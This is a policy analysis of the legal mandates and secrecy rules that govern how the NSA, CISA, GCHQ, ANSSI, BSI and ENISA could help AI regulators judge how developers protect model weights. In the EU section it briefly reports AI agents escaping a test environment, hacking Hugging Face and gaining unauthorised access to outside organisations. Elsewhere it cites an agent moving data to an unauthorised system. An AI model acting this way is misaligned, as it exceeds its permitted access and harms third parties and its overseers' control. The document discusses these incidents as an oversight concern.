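The report has two weaknesses. Like the American review, it comes after the months of internal use in which a thief could already have taken the model. It also normally has to be complete, but a developer may black out passages if its own country's national security laws require this. An American company that had worked with the NSA on its defences might therefore have to withhold the details that a European assessor would most want to read.

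### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

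Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained those questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to make sure the developers had good cyber security and physical protection, and above all to learn how they prevent people or an AI from stealing the model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release.

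This is the clearest documented case in Britain, the United States or the EU of an AI body using legal powers to ask how developers protect their weights. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

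In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a conference in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, names the two companies and links the requests to incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were the August ones or later ones, and legal experts disagree over whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

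The incidents concern a model breaking out, which is a different problem from someone breaking in to steal one. The problems overlap, because a developer that cannot confine its own agent may also struggle to notice an intruder. But answers about one do not resolve questions about the other, and the Commission has not published the answers or said who is reading them. A developer could reply with several hundred pages about encryption, staff vetting and network design, and the value of the exercise would then depend on whom the AI Office could ask for help.

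### ENISA: access and testing, but not compliance

ENISA might seem the natural place to ask, since it is the EU's own cyber security agency. Its tasks in this area come mainly from the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on July 7. They concern using AI for defence and protecting Europe from AI-powered attacks:

- With the Commission, ENISA is to help write a blueprint for how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It was due in the last quarter of 2026.
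- With the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, ENISA is to set up a secure platform where organisations can test such models on defensive tasks. This was due in the same quarter.
- ENISA is also to publish guidance on AI-powered threats, help speed up the repair of software flaws and look for ways to share threat intelligence with AI companies.

The plan expressly separates the testing platform from enforcement. Participants will use it to test how well a model scans for weaknesses or helps repair them, not whether its developer complies with the AI Act. The Commission explains that the two kinds of testing need different skills and resources.

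ENISA staff who run the platform will learn a lot about frontier models and could share what they learn with the AI Office. But participants bring their own access keys and tools, so ENISA cannot see a developer's internal network through the platform. The plan gives ENISA no role in examining the security section of a Model Report. ENISA's legal mandate and its distance from national intelligence work also limit how much it could say about state attackers.

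Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and notes that Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The blueprint, which also will not bind developers, is supposed to include a fallback in case a company or foreign government cuts off access, a risk the UK institute has already faced.

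### The panel, contractors, seconded experts and the AI Board

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on evaluating and classifying models. The Commission invited applications in the summer of 2025 for up to 60 places. Panel members can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a risk at EU level. Such an alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry it out.

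The panel gives the AI Office specialists to call on. But its members have to cover every kind of systemic risk, from biological weapons to manipulation, and researching AI-assisted hacking doesn't give someone the same experience as defending a company against a foreign intelligence service. Members also have no right to pass on what an intelligence agency knows.

The AI Office can also buy expertise. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. One lot covered the risk that models help people carry out cyber attacks, so it again involves testing what models can do. A contractor with skilled attackers could in principle test a developer's defences too, but that would need a different contract and, in practice, the developer's consent.

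The Commission's scheme for seconded national experts would let an ANSSI or BSI specialist work inside the AI Office for years and help read developers' answers as they arrive. There is no public count of such experts at the AI Office and no published agreement with either agency. Individual postings are rarely announced, so some may not be publicly known.

The remaining route is the AI Board, where one representative from each member state helps coordinate how countries apply the Act. A government can send its cyber agency's views through its representative, and the Board can work with EU cyber security groups. The action plan suggests cooperation between the Board and the NIS Cooperation Group, where national cyber authorities meet, but the topic is how well critical infrastructure is prepared for attacks. The Board could help the AI Office find the right contact at ANSSI or BSI, but it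 is a poor place to discuss the details of one company's defences, because sharing them with 27 governments increases the risk of a leak.

### France: INESIA

France has gone further than the EU in connecting its cyber agency with AI evaluators. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which has four members:

- ANSSI.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
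- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing.
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms.

INESIA is not a separate legal body, and its members keep their own staff, budgets and powers, as do members of the American TRAINS task force. The SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, steers the institute with the economy ministry's directorate for business. ANSSI has been part of the SGDSN since the agency was created in 2009, according to its director's hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that ANSSI helped set up the institute.

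This arrangement avoids some of the difficulties seen in Washington, where the AI centre and the two cyber agencies belong to three departments. One secretariat can ask ANSSI for a hacking specialist and LNE for a testing method without creating a new agency or moving anyone to a new employer. But INESIA has no powers of its own, so it can't compel a developer to cooperate, and only the Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

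INESIA's programme has three parts: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating models' performance and reliability. Its regulatory work could include helping the AI Office, though no agreement between the two is public. In July 2025, an international network of AI institutes published a joint test of AI agents in which France and the Commission took part. Part of the test measured the agents' hacking skills.

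ANSSI had already worked with the data protection authority, the defence ministry's AI agency and the other three members on a general analysis of cyber risks to AI systems. Nineteen countries co-signed it. ANSSI then based an exercise on this analysis, held around the Paris AI summit, in which participants practised responding to a cyber attack on an AI system (ANSSI, 2025). The exercise was meant to spread good practice, bring AI and cyber security specialists together and explore how they could share information after a serious incident.

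The exercise addressed a real weakness, since a security specialist may not know where a model's weights go during training, and an AI engineer may not recognise the first signs of a break-in. People who have practised together will probably also cooperate faster in a real case. But the attack was imaginary, and nobody had to decide whether a particular company's protection was adequate.

### Germany: BSI beside the Federal Network Agency

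Germany has given the main role to a general regulator. Under the government's bill to apply the AI Act, which the cabinet approved in February 2026, the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, supervises most AI systems and coordinates the other authorities. BSI contributes its knowledge of cyber security.

In German cases, BSI would lend its expertise to the regulator, the Federal Network Agency. If a company sold an AI system for controlling a power grid, for instance, the regulator could ask BSI whether an attacker might take over the system. The regulator would remain responsible for the decision.

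This help covers AI systems on the German market but not frontier models as such. The Federal Network Agency has no power to enforce Article 55, so BSI's advice to it reaches the AI Office only if someone passes it on. National supervision has also been slow to start across the EU. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact.

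BSI has experience turning security advice into criteria that auditors can check. In 2021 it published a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services, covering security and robustness among other subjects. The catalogue predates today's frontier models and doesn't explain how to stop a state from stealing model weights, but AI Office officials could learn from how it translates a broad aim into evidence that a company must produce.

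BSI and ANSSI also publish joint advice. Their 2024 paper on AI coding assistants warns that employees may reveal confidential code to the assistant's provider and that developers may trust insecure output too readily. In 2025 they applied zero trust to systems built on language models, recommending that organisations limit what such a system can access, check its inputs and outputs, isolate risky actions and keep people in control of important decisions.

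These papers are published guidance, which commits the agencies to less than any other form of lending expertise. They show that the two agencies can agree on technical advice, which would matter if the AI Office wanted a joint opinion. But they are mainly for organisations that use AI, and the AI Office has to judge the companies that build it.

### Has anyone inspected a frontier developer?

There is no public sign that the AI Office, ENISA, ANSSI or BSI has examined a frontier developer's defences from the inside. The Commission has asked for information, a necessary first step, but has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. None of the three cyber agencies has said it is helping to assess the replies.

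One obstacle is that nearly all frontier developers are American, with their security teams and many of their data centres in the United States. The AI Office can threaten to keep a model out of the EU market, but it would need permission to send a team into a building in California. A developer might also hesitate to let French or German government hackers study its network, and the US government might object even if the company agreed.

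The main exception is Mistral, which is based in Paris, so ANSSI could work with it under French law. But Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and those weights don't need protection from theft. Experience with Mistral would help more with methods than with the hardest cases.

The AI Office could still get useful evidence at a distance by having an ANSSI specialist read the outside security reviews and then sending the developer follow-up questions. The answers might show, for instance, that the developer had left states out of its security goal without a good reason.

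### Thirty-six people, and plans for 2027

For such work, the AI Office needs staff who can choose the outside experts and understand their findings. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit using the new powers had 36 staff. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not enforce laws, was more than five times as large. The comparison is rough, because the British institute also does basic research and the AI Office can draw on other parts of the Commission. But the 36 staff have to deal with loss of control, manipulation and other risks as well as security, and nobody has published how many of them have experience defending networks.

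Some critics worry more about how the AI Office uses its powers. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so the dispute may be partly about timing. The requests in August answered some of this criticism, but more requests will also give the same small team more technical material to read.

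In its action plan, the Commission acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and says the EU urgently needs some of that expertise within its borders. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. The Commission also intends to propose criteria for outside evaluators and, in 2027, to support a new European evaluation centre whose work must include cyber security.

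The centre would test what models can do and whether developers' safeguards work. The Code of Practice treats protection against theft as one of those safeguards, so the centre could in principle assess it too, but the European Commission does not mention this. Developers would use the centre to help show compliance, and the AI Office would benefit from its findings. The centre would therefore need rules to keep it from getting too close to the companies it tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises one workshop the AI Office has already held on this subject.

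A second workshop, planned for January 2027, comes closer to security assessment. Its subject is "embedded evaluation", in which independent outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, suggests that these outsiders might see unreleased models, monitoring systems and incident records. With that access, they could find out how a developer actually stores its weights instead of relying on the description in its Model Report.

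The AI Office has not decided who would qualify, how long they would stay or what they could publish. One of its questions for the workshop is how to judge experts whose previous work is confidential. Specialists from ANSSI, BSI or an intelligence service would face this difficulty because they can't list their most relevant operations on an application.

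## What each cyber agency is legally allowed to do for a regulator

A cyber agency can lend its expertise only within its mandate, the tasks and powers the law gives it. A regulator needs to know whom the agency may help, whether it may inspect a private company, and whether its findings may lead to a fine or an order. All six agencies that lend expertise may advise other public bodies in some form. Only ANSSI and BSI have broad powers to inspect private companies, and only in certain industries. No published law requires any of the six to check how well frontier developers protect their model weights.

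### The NSA and government systems

The NSA's defensive powers apply mainly to "national security systems", government computer systems that hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which replaced directives from 1990 and 2022, the NSA's director is the "National Manager" for these systems. The director can examine them for weaknesses after notifying the agency that owns them, and can issue emergency directives that require the agency's head to deal with a threat.

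The memorandum, which President Trump signed on June 12, 2026, also covers contractors that run such systems for an agency (National Law Review, 2026). If an AI developer operated a classified system for the Pentagon, the NSA could examine that system. But the servers a developer uses to train its commercial models normally serve its own business, so the NSA would need the company's permission to test them.

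The memorandum lets the NSA work with NIST, CISA and private companies, but only to carry out the NSA's duties towards national security systems. It also provides for NSA staff to join the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, the part of the White House budget office that oversees civilian agencies' computer systems. The two sides had 60 days to write any agreements needed for these postings. The memorandum makes no similar provision for CAISI.

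Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs US intelligence agencies, lets them provide technical knowledge or expert staff to any federal department, though the lending agency's general counsel must approve each loan of staff. The NSA can therefore lend CAISI a specialist without a new law, as long as its general counsel approves and the two agencies settle who pays.

### The 1987 division between NIST and the NSA

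The NSA once had a much wider role. In 1984 a directive from President Reagan made its director responsible for the security of all US information systems. In an internal memo, Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, acknowledged that the agency had "engineered" the directive and that it had pushed aside the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memo and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

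Congress reversed most of this with the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988). The act made the standards bureau responsible for writing security standards for ordinary federal computer systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", according to the text reproduced by the digital rights group EFF. The NSA kept its responsibility for military and classified systems.

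Under the U.S. Code, NIST's standards for federal agencies still do not apply to national security systems. The 2011 edition requires NIST to consult the NSA, among others, when it writes standards. Another section of the U.S. Code requires NIST's information security advisory board to include at least one member from the NSA. NIST's expertise also reaches national security systems, because NSPM-12 makes NIST's standards the minimum for them unless the committee in charge of those systems decides otherwise.

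Under this long-standing legal model for borrowing expertise, the intelligence agency advises and the civilian body decides. Supporters of civilian oversight can cite it as a precedent, but it covers only standards for the government's own computers. It doesn't give NIST authority over AI developers, and it didn't prevent the president from making the NSA's director the judge of frontier models in Executive Order 14409.

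### Section 6601 and the guidance on theft by states

Congress gave the NSA's AI centre a legal basis only in December 2024, through the annual defence act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* (U.S. Congress) lists its functions:

- Develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or manipulating it in order to undermine its security.
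- Promote the secure use of AI among managers of national security systems and companies that supply the military.
- Carry out any other functions that the NSA's director considers appropriate.

The last item is broad enough to include helping CAISSI, but the director decides whether to provide that help. The director may also close the centre from late December 2027, after giving the congressional intelligence committees at least six months' notice and an explanation. A body that relied on the centre's expertise would therefore have no legal guarantee that the centre would stay open.

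*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025), enacted a year later on December 18, 2025, also orders the director to develop guidance on protecting AI, including models, from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses that states could use for theft or sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would most help a rival with access to them. It must also set out ways to detect, respond to and recover from attacks.

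The director may work on the guidance with other agencies, researchers and companies that agree to take part, and may give them computing resources. Section 6601 sets no deadline. It requires the director to "publish" the guidance, but allows a classified version for recipients the director chooses. The NSA could therefore comply without the public or a foreign regulator seeing any of it.

As of early December 2026, no public document appears to carry the label of section 6601 guidance. The NSA has published material that covers parts of the subject:

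- In March 2026 it issued guidance on the AI supply chain, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes as covering training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services.
- In September came *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of sending American models millions of requests and using the answers to train their own models.
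- In October the NSA's centre, CAISSI and CISA jointly wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

The September advisory covers copying a model by querying it, not stealing its weights. The October document is further from the subject, because it defines an incident as an agent doing something that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. One example in NSA (2026) is an agent moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system. Better monitoring might help a developer notice a thief, but the practices do not cover how to withstand a state-level attacker.

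The three American agencies wrote the October guidance together, with CAISSI as a full author, and they could also write joint technical advice for section 6601. Until they do, a civilian official has no public NSA document to check a developer's claim against.

An earlier proposal, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have been easier for outsiders to follow because it required a public version of an NSA "AI Security Playbook" within 270 days. Under the bill, introduced in June 2025, NSA staff would have interviewed experts, visited the places where companies develop AI, and identified any level of security that a company could reach only with substantial government involvement. The bill expressly provided that this last task would not authorize regulation or enforcement. It had not become law by January 2026.

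### What the fiscal 2027 intelligence bill would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee approved in May 2026, would give the centre more tasks but no power over developers. Section 704 would have the centre provide a secure test facility for outside researchers and subsidise their use of it. Researchers could study unreleased commercial models there only with the developer's consent. The NSA could restrict their publications only to protect classified or proprietary information.

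Other federal agencies, including CAISI's parent NIST, could use the facility if they paid the costs. The NSA would advise developers based on the tests, including on security threats to their models, and developers could decide whether to follow the advice.

Section 704 directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

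Section 701 would create a three-year pilot, much like the one in Senator Warner's bill, for sharing threat intelligence with companies that supply AI to the military or intelligence agencies. The pilot could not set standards or even best practices. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit hostile foreign activity. Without the NSA's permission, they could share it only with other eligible companies and the intelligence agencies. CAISSI is neither, so a developer warned by the NSA that foreign hackers had entered its network might be unable to tell CAISSI what the warning contained.

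### The NSA's influence beyond its published powers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of early October 2026 for forming partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include technical support similar to what military suppliers already receive.

In practice the agency may have more influence than these texts suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and examines them more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The administration also asked developers to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

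VandeHei does not identify a legal basis for these steps. Some may have been requests that companies chose not to refuse, and others may have rested on export controls, which the Commerce Department had already used against Anthropic. NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex, so the public cannot see all of the agencies' instructions. A presidential memorandum can direct the NSA's staff, but it cannot by itself create a new legal duty for a private company. A regulator that had to defend a fine in court would need a firmer basis than informal pressure.

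### CISA: help on request

CISA can offer technical help to private companies as well as government bodies. Under the Homeland Security Act, if a company asks, CISA can assess its security or help it respond to an attack. CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so it cannot order an AI developer to change its network.

Executive Order 14409 largely keeps to this voluntary approach. The law firm Pillsbury describes a new clearinghouse, set up by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, that coordinates searches for software flaws and distributes fixes. AI companies take part by choice.

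CISA has one narrow power to demand information. If it finds a vulnerable system that appears to belong to critical infrastructure but can't identify the owner, it can subpoena the information it needs to warn that owner. For example, it could require an internet provider to reveal who uses an IP address. This power doesn't let CISA enter a building or read a developer's security files. CISA used to inspect private sites under a programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists, but Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023. Congress could give CISA a similar role inspecting AI data centres.

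Other laws limit what can be done with the information companies give CISA. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that CISA writes. A regulator generally can't base an enforcement action on information it got solely from such a report. Congress set this limit because companies might otherwise disclose as little as possible.

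The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave similar protection to companies that shared threat information voluntarily. It expired on January 30, 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). When such protection lapses, companies have less reason to share information with CISA, so the agency has less to pass on.

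### GCHQ and the NCSC: broad permission to advise

The NCSC acts under GCHQ's mandate in section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and has no founding law of its own. GCHQ may intercept communications and interfere with equipment only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad, or to prevent or detect serious crime. It may also give advice and assistance on protecting information, and this work is not restricted to those three purposes.

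GCHQ may advise the government, including the AI Security Institute. Since an amendment in 2016, it may also advise any other organisation or person, in Britain or abroad, where it considers this appropriate. This is the broadest permission any of the six lenders has. It would cover posting staff to the institute, reviewing a developer's security documents, or advising the EU AI Office.

The act gives the NCSC no power to enter a developer's premises or demand its records. GCHQ can obtain warrants to hack equipment for intelligence work on national security and crime, but not for routine checks on a company's compliance. If a developer agreed to a test, the NCSC could attack its systems without such a warrant. The inspection clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give new powers to the government, which could then ask the NCSC for specialists.

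Section 4 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ disclose information when necessary for its own functions or for criminal proceedings. Because advising the government is one of those functions, the NCSC can tell an official that a developer's defences are weak. But the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally keeps intercepted communications out of British court proceedings. An official who learned from an intercept that a foreign service had stolen a model would need other evidence to prove it in court.

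### ANSSI and BSI: inspectors for selected industries

France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI can do more for a regulator than the American and British agencies can because they also supervise companies. Both agencies learn about state attackers by defending government networks. Their countries' intelligence services also share information with them through standing coordination groups.

In France, a 2013 military planning law lets the prime minister order security checks on operators of vital importance, such as energy and transport companies. ANSSI can carry out these checks, as can another state service or an approved private firm, and the operator pays. France keeps the list of these operators secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes an AI developer.

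Germany rewrote the law governing BSI in December 2025 to apply NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important industries. BSI is itself the regulator under these rules. It can now require the most important companies in those industries to show that they meet the security rules, and its inspectors can enter their premises during business hours. It can also impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

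NIS2 covers cloud computing, which could include a frontier AI developer that sells access to its models over the internet, although it does not list such developers as an industry. The country where a cloud company has its main EU establishment normally supervises it. For many American technology companies that is Ireland, so Irish authorities might have the power to inspect. France and Germany have larger cyber agencies, ANSSI and BSI, and Ireland could ask them for support because NIS2 lets national authorities help one another.

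Even a successful NIS2 inspection might not help the AI Office, because the directive lets authorities exchange confidential information with the Commission only where necessary to apply the directive itself. If BSI found poorly guarded model weights during an inspection, it would need another legal basis to send the details to the AI Office for enforcing the AI Act.

German law also lets BSI examine computer products on the market and ask their makers for information. BSI must share its findings with other federal supervisory authorities that need them, so it could support the Federal Network Agency in a case about an AI product. But the sharing rule covers only German authorities, and testing a product does not involve inspecting the data centre where its developer stores the model's weights.

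### ENISA: advice without inspection powers

ENISA's mandate comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which requires it to support EU institutions as well as member states. The AI Office can therefore ask ENISA for advice on what counts as adequate protection for model weights. The AI Act also gives ENISA a permanent seat on the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, researchers and civil society. Neither law lets ENISA enter a company's premises or demand its documents.

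The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, shows how legislators could give ENISA a larger role in enforcement. In urgent cases, the Commission can ask ENISA for an analysis to help it decide whether a product complies. The AI Act has no such procedure for Article 55. The AI Office could still ask ENISA for an opinion, but the two would have to agree on staff and timing each time.

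In January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2019 act. Under the proposal, ENISA would issue early warnings of threats, help companies recover from ransomware and manage information about software flaws. Accompanying changes to NIS2 would have ENISA help coordinate the supervision of companies that operate in several countries. These changes could make it easier to bring Irish, French and German specialists together, but would still leave inspections to national authorities.

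### The national security limit in the EU treaties

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The intelligence services that watch foreign hackers therefore work for national governments, and the AI Office can't order them to share what they know. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

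Article 4(2) leaves part of this subject under EU law. In 2020, in a case about rules that made telecoms companies keep customer data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries can't escape EU law simply by saying that a measure protects national security. By the same reasoning, the AI Office can require a developer to defend its model against foreign states, since that duty falls on a company selling in the EU market. But it can't compel a national agency to help it decide whether the defences are good enough.

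Member states can still help voluntarily. The EU already has an intelligence analysis centre that relies on contributions from national services. France could likewise second an ANSSI specialist to the AI Office, or send it a written warning about a method that state hackers use. The AI Office's access to this knowledge would then vary by government. A country that hosts a promising AI developer may be less willing to describe that company's weaknesses than an American competitor's.

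The table separates limits that governments could remove by agreement from those that only legislation could remove. An agreement between public bodies does not replace a developer's consent where the table lists that consent as required.

| Agency | May it help an AI body? | May it inspect a private company? | May its findings support enforcement? | Possible by agreement | Needs new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
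| NSA | Yes, if its lawyers approve loans of staff | Only with consent, or if the company runs a national security system | Possibly, but CAISSI has no power to enforce rules | Postings to CAISSI; joint tests of willing developers | Compulsory inspections and penalties |
| CISA | Yes | Only with consent | Yes, but generally not incident reports under the 2022 law | Joint reviews of willing developers | Compulsory inspections; wider use of incident reports |
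| GCHQ and NCSC | Yes, in Britain or abroad | Only with consent | Yes, as advice; intercepted communications generally can't go before a court | Postings to the AI Security Institute; tests of willing developers | Compulsory inspections; use of intercepts in court |
| ANSSI | Yes | Yes, in industries covered by security law | Yes, under French security law | Secondments and advice to the AI Office | Inspections for the AI Act; freer sharing of NIS2 findings |
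| BSI | Yes | Yes, in industries covered by security law | Yes, under German security law | Secondments and advice to the AI Office | Inspections for the AI Act; freer sharing of NIS2 findings |
| ENISA | Yes | No | Yes, as advice | A standing arrangement to advise the AI Office | Inspection powers; a treaty change to compel national services to share intelligence |

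## What secrecy rules stop a borrowed expert from sharing

A cyber agency can lawfully lend an expert and still forbid that person to share the knowledge that makes the loan worthwhile. Suppose France's ANSSI posts a specialist to the EU AI Office, which is assessing a developer's claim that no foreign state could steal its model weights. The specialist has read a secret American report, shared with France, about a foreign intelligence service that breaks into data centres through one manufacturer's remote-management chip, which lets technicians control a server from a distance. The developer's servers contain that chip. Several rules determine whether the specialist can tell anyone at the AI Office about the report.

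### Classification, clearances and approved rooms

Governments classify information by the damage its release could do. In the United States, "top secret" means release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and two lower levels cover less serious harm. Britain and France have similar scales. A document's level limits who may read it and how they may store, copy and send it. The specialist therefore can't type the chip's name into the AI Office's ordinary case file, or email it to the colleague drafting questions for the developer.

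To read a secret, a person needs a security clearance for its classification level. Vetting covers matters such as finances and foreign contacts and often takes months. Under the need-to-know rule, the person must also need the information for their work. A cleared manager who handles copyright cases would not qualify to hear about the chip, and the engineer who most needs to hear about it may not have a clearance.

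People may read and discuss the most sensitive material only in approved rooms, which are built to keep out eavesdroppers and phones. An AI body without such a room has to send its staff to another agency's. The AI Office's staff could take the developer's network diagram into the room and compare it with the American report, but any notes that drew on the report would also be secret and have to stay there.

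### Originator control and allies' intelligence

Even if the specialist's manager had a clearance, a need to know and an approved room, the specialist would still need permission to share the report from the American agency that wrote it. This rule, called originator control, lets whoever supplied secret information decide who else may see it. The report may depend on a single informant or one hacked server, and the American agency could lose that source if a leak exposed it.

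The US classification order of 2009 relaxed the rule between American agencies. One agency may pass another agency's classified information to a third that meets the usual conditions, unless the originating agency has marked the document as requiring its permission. An NSA specialist posted to CAISI could therefore share some other agencies' reports with cleared colleagues but would need the originating agency's permission to share others. Intelligence from foreign governments has stricter protection.

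Allies take the secrecy of shared intelligence seriously. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain about their treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The White House objected, even though an American court had already made findings about his treatment public. The British government later cited the damage to allies' trust when it asked Parliament to allow secret hearings in civil cases.

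Agencies may also require permission before anyone acts on intelligence in a way that could expose its source. If the AI Office suddenly asked every developer about one brand of chip, the foreign intelligence service might guess that someone had discovered its method.

### Secrecy for life

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 sets a stricter rule for GCHQ staff than for most other officials. Present and former members of the intelligence agencies commit an offence if they disclose, without authority, any information about security or intelligence obtained through their work, even if the disclosure is harmless. For most other civil servants, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging. Two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, one on loan from GCHQ and one from a university, could therefore repeat the same remark and face different legal risks. The government can extend the stricter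 rule to other people by notifying them.

The duty has no end date, so it would still apply to a GCHQ specialist who moved permanently to the institute. Americans with clearances sign a lifelong secrecy agreement. Former NSA employees must also submit writing about their work for review before publishing it.

These duties can make an expert more cautious than the rules require. Someone who can't remember whether a detail came from a secret report or a conference talk has good reason to keep quiet.

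### Freedom-of-information exemptions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to government departments, including the one responsible for the AI Security Institute, but not to GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. Section 23 also exempts any information a department holds that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. Officials can withhold this information without weighing the public interest in releasing it, and they can refuse even to confirm that they hold it.

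A request for the number of GCHQ staff on loan to the institute could fail on secrecy grounds, so the lack of a public figure is only weak evidence that there are few of them.

A 1959 US law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities and the names, titles, salaries and number of its employees. The EU's rules on access to documents require institutions to refuse a request if release would undermine public security. Institutions may release a document classified as confidential or higher only with its originator's consent.

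### Limits on using what a developer discloses

Other rules protect the developer's secrets from the government. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

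Article 78 would also cover the specialist from ANSSI, who couldn't simply send the developer's network diagram to former colleagues in Paris for a second opinion. But it does not stop the AI Office from using the diagram as evidence against the developer. Some American rules restrict this kind of use.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about attacks and the defences they used. According to the text published by GovInfo, agencies may use this information only for listed purposes, such as identifying a threat or prosecuting espionage. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, but it may inform the writing or implementation of cyber security rules for computer systems.

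If a developer sent CISA traces of an intruder on the server holding its model weights, a CISA specialist on loan to an American regulator could not use that submission to justify a fine, but could use it to help write a better rule for all developers. The act also still permits legally compelled investigations, so a regulator with the power to demand the server's logs might obtain the same facts independently.

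The act was still in force in early December 2026, but its latest extension lasts only until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Its original term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions, including one that ran to January 30, 2026. Business groups want Congress to renew the act for ten years through the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force will keep its protection.

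H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISSI into law, would go further. The House Science Committee's text would bar any American government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the centre. It has no exception for writing cyber security rules. The centre would also need the developer's consent to publish the information.

These limits encourage developers to be candid, and an institute without legal powers needs that candour. But they could also leave the most revealing evidence about a developer's defences with a body that can't pass it to anyone able to act on it. The bill doesn't make clear whether a regulator could use the same fact if it learned it another way. If it couldn't, a developer could protect itself from enforcement by disclosing the fact to the centre first.

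### The problem of secret reasons

A regulator that relies on an intelligence agency's knowledge faces a dilemma, which can be set out in four steps:

1. To fine a company or restrict its product, a regulator must give reasons that the company can contest.
2. When the question is whether a hostile state could break in, the best reasons may be secret.
3. The regulator can't reveal those reasons without permission from whoever supplied them.
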